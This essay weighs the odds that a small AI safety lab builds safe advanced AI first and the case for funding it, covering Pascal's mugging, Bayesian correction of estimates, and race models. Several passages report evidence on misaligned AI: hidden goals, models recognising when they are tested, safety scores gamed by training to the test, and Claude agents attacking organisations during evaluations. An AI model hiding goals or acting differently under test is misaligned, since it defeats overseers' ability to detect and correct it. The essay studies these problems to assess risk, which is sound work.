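The design answers some of Yudkowsky's objections better than Karnofsky did, because nobody trains the Predictor to choose explanations for their effect on readers. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a prediction that the bank will survive might also have come true. Bengio and colleagues would sometimes let the outer code choose the safer of two such predictions. The system would then again be choosing predictions by their consequences, but in code that people can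 inspect.

Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* reported. This is notable because he had been one of the field's most alarmed researchers and had felt desperate three years earlier. But he was talking about what is possible, and LawZero may not be able to afford to build such an AI. Its entire C$300 million is less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in three days, yet Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

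He hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at full scale. LawZero is therefore much more likely to have its work used by the first developer, which is event (b), than to build the first advanced AI itself.

### Can anyone do it with present methods?

Yudkowsky is now far more pessimistic than Karnofsky was in 2012. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that no lab, however careful, can make a superintelligence safe with anything like current methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, without knowing what most of them do.

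Many different motives could produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, which led them to energy-rich foods, but people later invented sweeteners with no energy. A superintelligence would have far more options than it had in training, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect its aims to depart even further from its makers' intentions. As in Karnofsky's scenario, nobody would get a second attempt. If this is right, P(safe | first) is close to zero for every lab, and it hardly matters which one is first.

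Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how anyone could know such a thing in advance, and the same question applies to Yudkowsky's own claim here. His best answer is that the methods have changed. In 2012 he was defending a plan to design a system that its makers understood, whereas today's developers do not understand theirs. That is a good reason to lower his estimate but a weaker reason for near certainty, because the analogy with evolution ignores that developers can test a model, change its training and try again.

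Karnofsky co-wrote one of the more reassuring assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. This does not contradict his 90%, which was about an all-powerful system that nobody had tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a more detailed argument. It argues that the models probably cannot do much in secret, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop most attempts at serious harm. It also argues that a model is very unlikely to be badly misaligned in most situations without anyone having noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour.

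In this argument, only the four reasons for thinking that the models have no serious hidden misalignment could apply to advanced AI. A system too capable for people to correct by force could, by definition, do a great deal in secret and get past most safeguards. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the models have such misalignment, and each reason halves the odds. If the reasons are independent, the chance falls to 1.5%. If all four would fail together because the models can recognise tests, they count as one reason, and the chance falls only to 11%. One limitation listed in the report is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

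In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz identified the difficulty of the safety problem as the question the two sides most need to settle. He thought Anthropic could succeed if the problem mainly needs competent people who care about safety, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if it is much harder than that. A lab's carefulness raises P(safe | first) a great deal if the problem is the easier kind, but hardly at all if it is the harder kind.

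### What researchers found in 2026

Some of the most encouraging results show good behaviour spreading beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. In tests where the models faced fictional dilemmas themselves, misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

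When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not on separate audits. A lab could therefore report an excellent safety score without making its model much safer. Anthropic made a similar point in November, writing that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

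Jack Lindsey, writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, was less hopeful. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that generalize better than the usual ones. But going from giving advice to facing a fictional dilemma is a much smaller change than going from a model people can stop to one they cannot.

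An outside review in October helps to separate good behaviour from lack of ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

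A low risk of this kind could rise quickly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.1%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but would then have a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 9%. The METR review is therefore good news about the models of July 2026 but provides little support for a high P(safe | first).

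A better-behaved model can also be more dangerous. In *Claude Mythos* (April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's Mythos model highly aligned in ordinary use, with fewer mistakes than earlier models. People will trust such a model with more important work and watch it less. If mistakes become half as common but each does four times the damage, the expected damage doubles.

### What can an outsider learn?

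Anthropic publishes more about its failures than most labs do, so its disclosures show how much an outsider can learn when a company co-operates. Its 186-page August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company admitted overlooking an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during evaluations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*.

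It is unfair to count these disclosures against Anthropic when comparing it with a lab that discloses nothing. If a lab finds and reports 80% of its incidents, four reports suggest it had about five, while a lab that reports no incidents may have had none or twenty.

Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but under conditions the company sets. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

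METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risks from using AI to speed up AI research. Its staff studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but also said that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

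In October Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that six people could not audit a frontier lab. They would have to read everything the company produced while also designing their own tests.

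There is much less evidence about SSI, which had released no model or research paper by mid-November 2026. Outsiders can find out who runs it and what they have promised, but without SSI's help they cannot learn how it trains its models, what its tests have found, or whether its leaders have ever delayed an experiment because of a warning sign. Its secrecy may protect a valuable idea, so it is only weak evidence of carelessness. But it leaves outsiders with no good reason for a confident estimate in either direction.

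### Setting a range

The table lists three possibilities for how hard it might be to make AI safe, with an illustrative chance that a careful lab's AI is safe in each. The last three columns show how likely three different readers might consider each one.

| How hard is it to make advanced AI safe? | Chance that a careful lab's AI is safe | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
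| Careful work with present methods is enough | 90% | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| It takes a new method and time to test it | 30% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Nobody can do it with anything like present knowledge | 2% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| **P(safe \| first)** | | **63%** | **40%** | **13%** |

The three readers agree completely on how well a careful lab would do in each case, but their answers still differ by a factor of almost five. Someone who thinks a particular lab is careless, or expects its rivals to rush it, should lower the figures in the second column, especially the 30%, which depends on the lab having time for tests.

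New evidence can change how much weight a reader gives each of the three cases. Suppose a lab trains a model to behave well, then builds a much more capable one by the same method, and outside testers check whether the good behaviour lasts in situations unlike any used in training. Assume the chance that it lasts is 80% if present methods are enough, 40% if safety takes a new method, and 20% if nobody can make AI safe. A success would raise the undecided reader's estimate from 40% to 58%, and a failure would lower it to 24%.

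Outsiders could also run a blind test by training hidden goals into some copies of a model, leaving others alone, and asking the lab's researchers to identify the altered ones. If the researchers found nearly all of them, with few false alarms, that would be good evidence that they could also find a hidden goal that arose by accident. Good scores on familiar tests should hardly change the estimate. Evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested should lower it, because earlier good results would then count for less.

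Evidence about Claude applies only partly to a lab that uses a different method, as Sutskever says SSI does. So does Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which concerns methods like today's. SSI's researchers may already know enough to choose among the three columns, but until they let outsiders test a model, everyone else can reasonably use a range of roughly 13% to 63%.

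## Is a small chance of success reason enough to support the organisation?

A lab with a 1% chance of being first, and a 40% chance that its AI is safe if it is first, has a 0.4% chance of building safe AI first. Many small groups must have a far lower chance than that. Some supporters reply that this hardly matters, because so much is at stake. Their argument has four premises:

1. If the organisation succeeds, it saves everyone alive and makes a vast number of future lives possible.
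2. A donation raises the chance of success by some amount, however small.
3. The value of a gamble is its expected value, the payoff multiplied by its probability.
4. Ordinary good works, such as preventing malaria, have far smaller payoffs.

If a donation has a one in a billion chance of saving 8 billion people, it saves eight lives on average. If success would also save a quadrillion future people, the average is about a million lives. On this reasoning, a large enough payoff can make up for any probability above zero.

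The future may be worth less than this assumes. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity faces high risks should usually value reducing them less. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction every century, for ever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the danger from this century would add only one more. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing this century's danger would add 200 centuries. The enormous payoff therefore depends on little else threatening humanity once AI is safe.

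### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile at almost any probability that God exists. The victim is nearly sure that the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a number of deaths large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however low a probability the victim gives the threat.

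The stranger can name a larger number with almost no effort. The expression 3^^^3 has five characters, but it stands for a tower of powers containing about 7.6 trillion threes. A common rule assigns higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, but it does not help here because the numbers grow much faster than the descriptions do.

Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward later. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger is honest, the mugger only has to promise more than a trillion times what the wallet is worth. Pascal believes in maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives the mugger a more respectable argument, taken from research on extinction risks and humanity's long-term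 potential.

Most people would keep the wallet. Anyone who would keep it but would give to MIRI because of the stakes alone has to explain why the two cases differ.

### How small is tiny?

Both sides of the MIRI debate agreed that high stakes alone were not reason enough to support the organisation. In 2012 Karnofsky called the appeal to even a tiny chance a form of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who had invented the mugging to illustrate what he considered a fallacy, said that people trying to prevent extinction should not argue from low probabilities of large effects. He argued that the world offered at least some medium-probability ways to reduce the danger, and that these would beat the improbable ones if the same money could fund either. He also argued that someone who accepts any probability, however tiny, no longer has to consider evidence. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in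 2010. He thought the arguments he heard for such charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the plan or the people carrying it out.

This agreement is why the probability of success mattered so much. If any chance above zero were enough, donors could have ignored the difference between 10% and one in a billion. Once Yudkowsky had rejected that argument, MIRI needed more than a tiny chance of success to justify donations. One participant in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* told him that if multiplying a huge benefit by a low probability wasn't allowed, there seemed to be no reason to donate. Yudkowsky answered that the impossible can sometimes be done, but he could not give a probability.

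The two sides had not agreed on how small a probability had to be to count as "tiny". Karnofsky did not think a low probability was enough to make something a Pascal's mugging. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, he wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. He worried about probabilities that had no support. He was not comfortable putting the institute's chance above any threshold, but he accepted that someone confident it was above 0.01% would reach different conclusions.

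The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum without having an exact estimate. For instance, he couldn't say how likely copper prices were to do very well over 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in 1,000 or more. He also compared donating with voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and few people would call voting a mugging. A one in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point lowers it by one in a billion on average, which equals about seven lives at the 2010 world population.

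| Chance | Example |
|---|---|
| 10% | What Shulman took "medium" to mean |
| 1% | Also medium, on Soares's account of the debate |
| 0.01% | Karnofsky's example of a minimum that would change the conclusion |
| 1 in 10 million | One vote decides a presidential election |
| 1 in a billion | How far Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations might reduce the risk of extinction |
| No grounded estimate | The mugger carries out the threat |

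The percentages are a whole organisation's chance of success, while the vote and the donations are examples of what one person can change. MIRI could therefore have a 1% chance of success even if any one of its donors has very little effect.

Beckstead's reply works only if the minimum has some support. Jaan Tallinn, who donated to the institute, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. In the call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, Dario Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb. Karnofsky added that nobody present knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. People in that position might do better to work on something else than to prepare advice for the bomb squad. A high probability of danger is good evidence that the problem deserves attention, but very little evidence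 about whether a particular group can help.

### An estimate of 1,000 that counts for about 1

Suppose someone calculates that a gift to a small lab does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary gift. The calculation is rough, but as likely to be too low as too high. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that a donor should still expect the gift to do much less good than calculated, because gifts that good are rare.

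He gave the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at 3.66 stars, the average for the site. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred such reviews scored 4.88. The more evidence there was about a beer, the further its score could move from the average.

For charities, Karnofsky used bell curves. A donor starts with a prior, a range of expectations formed before seeing the estimate, with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of spread). If the estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of e, the corrected value is

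(m ÷ s² + X ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate that gives less weight to the less certain of the two. Suppose an ordinary gift does one unit of good, and m and s are both 1. The estimate is 1,000, with an error of 1,000, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2,000. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of one millionth. The corrected value is 1.001 ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001, which is only 0.1% more than the value of an ordinary gift.

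Many people make a simpler correction, which Karnofsky thought was far too weak. They assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, so they multiply it by 0.01%. A claim of a million units then still counts for 100, and a mugger can always raise that figure by claiming more. If the estimate's error is as large as the claim, Karnofsky's formula gives 1.000001 units. Bigger claims add less under his formula because he assumed that the error grows with the claim.

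If research reduces the error from 1,000 to 10, the corrected value rises from 1.001 to about 11. An organisation therefore has a reason to answer its critics and test its plans, which it would lack if donors looked only at the size of the stakes. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends the related view that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action.

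### Does the answer depend on the bell curve?

Almost all of the correction comes from the choice of prior. A bell curve has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. If its mean and standard deviation are both 1, a true value of 1,000 is 999 standard deviations above the mean. Even a million independent estimates of 1,000, each with a standard error of 1,000, would raise the corrected value only to about 500. Anyone who received a million such estimates should conclude that the prior was wrong.

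*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives several arguments against priors this confident. Shulman pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, a charity has only about one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the average, so such a prior could rule out successes that have already happened.

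He also showed that the prior, which is a belief about charities, absurdly implies that humanity almost certainly has no long future. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some past work, such as tracking asteroids, was immensely valuable for its cost, and the prior makes work that valuable practically impossible.

Another way to test a prior is to imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if a charity's enormous claim is true, and is fair if the claim is false. Someone who initially gives the claim one chance in a trillion should think it about as likely as not after 40 heads in a row. Most people would be convinced much sooner, so their real prior must be higher than one in a trillion.

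A prior with fatter tails still discounts large claims, but by much less. In one example from the reply, a charity's chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is one in 1,000, and its chance of saving at least 100,000 is one in a million. The larger effect is 100 times as valuable but 1,000 times as rare, so before any evidence its expected value to a donor is a tenth as large. Evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference. Such evidence is hard to get, but it is possible. For example, the odds against meeting a particular acquaintance in a foreign city may be billions to one, yet a good look at the person's face is enough to establish that it has happened.

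If the tails are fatter still, so that an effect 100 times as large is only 50 times as rare, the largest claims dominate every decision and the donor should pay Pascal's mugger. Karnofsky thought the real dividing line was whether the chance of an effect falls faster than the effect grows. He said his conclusions would hold broadly for any reasonable prior in which it does. Toby Ord, a co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should correct their estimates but denied that a bell curve was the right prior for Pascal's mugger.

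The critics are right that 1.001 is too low to take literally, since the best charities are hundreds of times more effective than ordinary ones. Karnofsky is also right that a rough estimate of an enormous benefit needs a large correction. Neither side has shown how large that correction should be for an organisation like MIRI, because nobody has a record of enough similar organisations to tell how common extreme results are. Karnofsky himself trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

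### Fifty thousand swaps

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain, finite good. Most people dislike the view, but it is hard to avoid.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. This looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

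There are three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- Accept every trade. This is reckless, and leads to fanaticism.
- Refuse at some point. This is timid, because it means turning down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting them.
- Say that every ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first. "Better than" then no longer works like "taller than".

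Hayden Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One alternative is that value has a ceiling, so extra lives matter less as the total approaches it. The value of saving a million people today could then depend on how many people lived happily in an ancient civilisation. A donor might have to study ancient history before choosing a charity, even though no donation can affect the past.

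The usual reply is to accept a ceiling on value anyway and choose it carefully. One formula, which leaves out everyone who has already lived, gives n good lives a value of 1 − 1 ÷ n². Ten certain lives are then worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of any number of lives is worth at most 0.90. This value levels off far too early, since following it would mean sacrificing billions of people to avoid a 10% risk. If the value is instead n ÷ (n + 10 billion), it takes more than 90 billion certain lives to outweigh a 90% chance of any number, however large. The same formula makes a one in a billion chance of saving humanity worth no more than about ten certain lives, however many future people there might be.

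The reply doesn't address Wilkinson's point about history, and a supporter of fanaticism can fairly call the formula arbitrary. But the reply shows that someone can consistently care about extinction and refuse the mugger. Neither a ceiling like this nor a rule of ignoring chances below one in a billion would exclude supporting an organisation with a 1% chance of success.

### What does a donor buy?

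A donation buys only a change in an organisation's chance of success. For example, a donor might have $100,000 to give to a charity that spends $5 million and has a 1% chance of success. The other figures in the table are invented.

| What the donor takes into account | Chance that the grant makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the grant gets credit for the whole project | 1 in 100 |
| The grant is 2% of the budget | 1 in 5,000 |
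| Doubling the budget would raise the chance only from 1% to 1.2% | 1 in 25,000 |
| There is an even chance that another donor would have filled the gap | 1 in 50,000 |
| Only one success in ten averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | 1 in 500,000 |

The final figure is 5,000 times smaller than the 1% the donor started with. Even so, if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the grant saves 16,000 lives on average, at about $6 each. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, the AI charity is still the better choice at face value unless its total chance of success, which the donor put at 1%, is below about one in 80,000. If that chance were one in a billion, each life would cost $62.5 million.

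So a donor who takes such estimates literally doesn't need a 10% chance of success, or even 0.1%. Shulman made much the same point in 2013. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, and most political campaigners will not change an election result, but their work can still be worth paying for. A donor who corrects rough estimates as Karnofsky did will want a far larger margin. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the work does harm.

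Direct estimates of the effect of a dollar have been very rough. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes a model drawn up by workshop participants. It assumes a 10% risk from AI, and that 100 good papers, costing $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. A dollar then reduces the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ 10 million, or three in a billion. The post equates this to a little over two lives per dollar, but its assumed population of 7 billion gives 21.

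That tenfold error matters less than the model's assumption that a careful researcher will build a safe AI. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who had only become careful would not know how to build one. He thought persuasion could usually do no more than make that researcher stop, and the next person would then build a dangerous system a little later. If he was right, the papers would delay dangerous AI a little, and their value would depend on what other people did with the extra time.

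An organisation may also have more money than it can use well. Tallinn said in 2011 that the institute seemed to have enough funding for its existing work, though he thought it should try to expand its research. Karnofsky reported in January 2012 that the institute's representatives had first implied it had no room for more funding, and later that it did, without explaining how they would use the money. A donor who believed everything the institute said about the stakes could therefore still have lacked a good estimate of what another $100,000 would change.

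Job seekers face a similar calculation. If a lab has 50 employees and a 1% chance of success, each employee's equal share of that chance is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. But the lab would otherwise have hired someone else. If that person would have done 90% as well, taking the job raises the lab's chance by only one in 50,000.

### Saving the money or building the field

When two uses of the same money would reduce the same danger, the size of the danger does not affect which is better. A grant that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 is better than one that lowers it by one in 500,000, whether the future holds 8 billion people or 8 quadrillion. Enormous stakes may be a reason to fund AI safety rather than work on malaria, but they cannot be a reason to fund MIRI rather than another way of making AI safe.

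In 2013 Shulman listed the alternatives that donors he had met in England were considering. They could support 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, or other groups that were bringing people into the field. They could pay researchers to compare ways of reducing the risk, or help GiveWell grow in the hope that it would later direct much larger sums to the best ones. They could also put their money in a fund and wait, as Karnofsky had recommended in 2012 to donors determined to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought that withholding money would also give the institute a reason to improve.

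Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten clever people trying to build Friendly AI for the next 20 years, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. Until the Center for Applied Rationality was established, he had been willing to divert some resources to it so that it could train people in clear thinking. After that, he thought the money should go to the hardest part of the problem.

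A colleague at MIRI partly agreed with Shulman. The colleague wrote that building a movement and learning which approaches worked were the most important tasks, but that mathematical research helped with both. In the colleague's account, the research attracted very able people, some of whom then became interested in strategy, and without it many of the best people had lost interest. This is a reasonable case for MIRI doing some research, but a weaker case for giving MIRI more money, since other groups could also attract people and learn what works.

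A donor who invested $100,000 in 2013 instead of giving it away, and earned 5% a year above inflation, would have about $189,000 in 2013 dollars by 2026. Waiting was better if each of those dollars does more than 53% as much good in 2026 as it would have done in 2013. The field was much more neglected in 2013, so an extra researcher could make more difference. But researchers in 2026 can test their ideas on powerful models, while MIRI's main research programme from 2017 largely failed. That failure favours savers over donors who paid for MIRI's research, though not necessarily over those who brought new people into the field. Investment returns also don't account for the risk that advanced AI arrives before savers spend the money, in which case they will have missed the chance to make it safer.

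## Does trying to be first make a safe outcome more likely?

A donation can raise a small lab's chance of success and still leave people less safe, if the lab's presence makes its rivals hurry. A donor therefore has to weigh the good and harm a careful organisation might do by joining the race.

### The case for entering

If somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, a careful organisation that stays out leaves the job to people who may be less careful. Anthropic has defended its existence this way. OpenAI made a similar argument earlier, writing in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added a more practical reason, which was that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

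The charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A lab that kept such a promise would do much less harm by entering, since it would never race another careful lab. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and its new principles of April 2026 dropped this commitment, as Euronews (2026) reported. By then the race was close enough that OpenAI might have had to act on the promise.

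Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on setting an example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him describing a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure makes its rivals copy them. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

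There is some evidence that setting an example works. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Mowshowitz thinks that neither company has fully delivered, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that a company in second place can set an example. Amodei's argument is therefore a better reason to be large and visible than to be first, and it hardly applies to SSI, which has published no methods for anyone to copy.

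### How an entrant can do harm

In the 2013 discussion of MIRI's odds, Wei Dai objected that a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies a project only if the project has no serious bad effects. He thought MIRI's work might bring advanced AI closer and, in its later stages, might directly create an unsafe AI. A defender of MIRI doubted that the work would do net harm, and was told that every AGI researcher doubts this about their own work.

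MIRI never built an advanced AI, but it may have helped others start. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, and DeepMind might well have found another investor. But Altman was there when OpenAI began, and his account makes it likely that the institute caused at least one frontier lab to start sooner, though nobody knows whether by weeks or years.

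OpenAI's founders did not want to leave advanced AI to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff later co-founded Anthropic and SSI. Each new lab added a competitor, although it could claim to be more careful than the last.

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, wrote that the company's staff understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (resignation post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). If the staff of four labs all reason this way, all four labs race, even though at most one of them can be the most responsible.

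A careful lab may also make building advanced AI seem more acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as arguing that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This effect is hard to measure. It depends on people noticing the lab, so it is a stronger objection to Anthropic than it was to the Singularity Institute.

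### Racing to the precipice

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much a race would reduce safety. The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Shulman contributed to it while he was at MIRI, so people at the institute were thinking about the danger of racing at the time of the argument with Dai. The model has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
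2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

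Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both teams know both numbers, and e is 1. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.0. The weaker team can match that only by taking no precautions at all, and then its AI would certainly cause a disaster. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

If e is 0.5, the stronger team can set its safety level at 0.8, for a score of 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its safety to 0.4 to match that score. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to it on average. Letting the rival win is also worth 0.4, since it gives an 80% chance of an outcome the weaker team values at 0.5. The weaker team therefore gains nothing by reducing its safety, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

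The calculation is different if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain, ε × s × e ÷ µ, equals the loss, ε ÷ n, when

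s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. At that level no team benefits from changing its safety while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2. At that value, the most capable team possible beats the least capable by two points, while a team can gain only one point by abandoning safety.

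| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

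Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk, and that the safest case is the one in which teams know nothing about their position in the race. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in.

The model also shows how much being more careful lowers a team's chance of winning. With no information and an enmity of 1, the five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4. If one team chooses 0.8 instead and the other four don't react, it wins only if it is at least 0.4 points more capable than the best of them, and its chance of winning falls from 20% to 6.6%.

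These percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody has measured. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and that every precaution slows them down. No team in the model can invent a safety method that causes little delay, publish it, or persuade the others to slow down, so the model leaves out most of the ways a small lab might do good. It is useful mainly for showing that teams can make a disaster likely even when they all want to avoid one.

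### Models that give different answers

The 2013 result about information may depend on each team choosing its level of safety only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to stay slow. This finding seems closer to the real situation, because a company that holds back wants to know whether its rival is holding back too. If so, a secretive entrant such as SSI makes restraint harder for the others. In the model, racing can also continue indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

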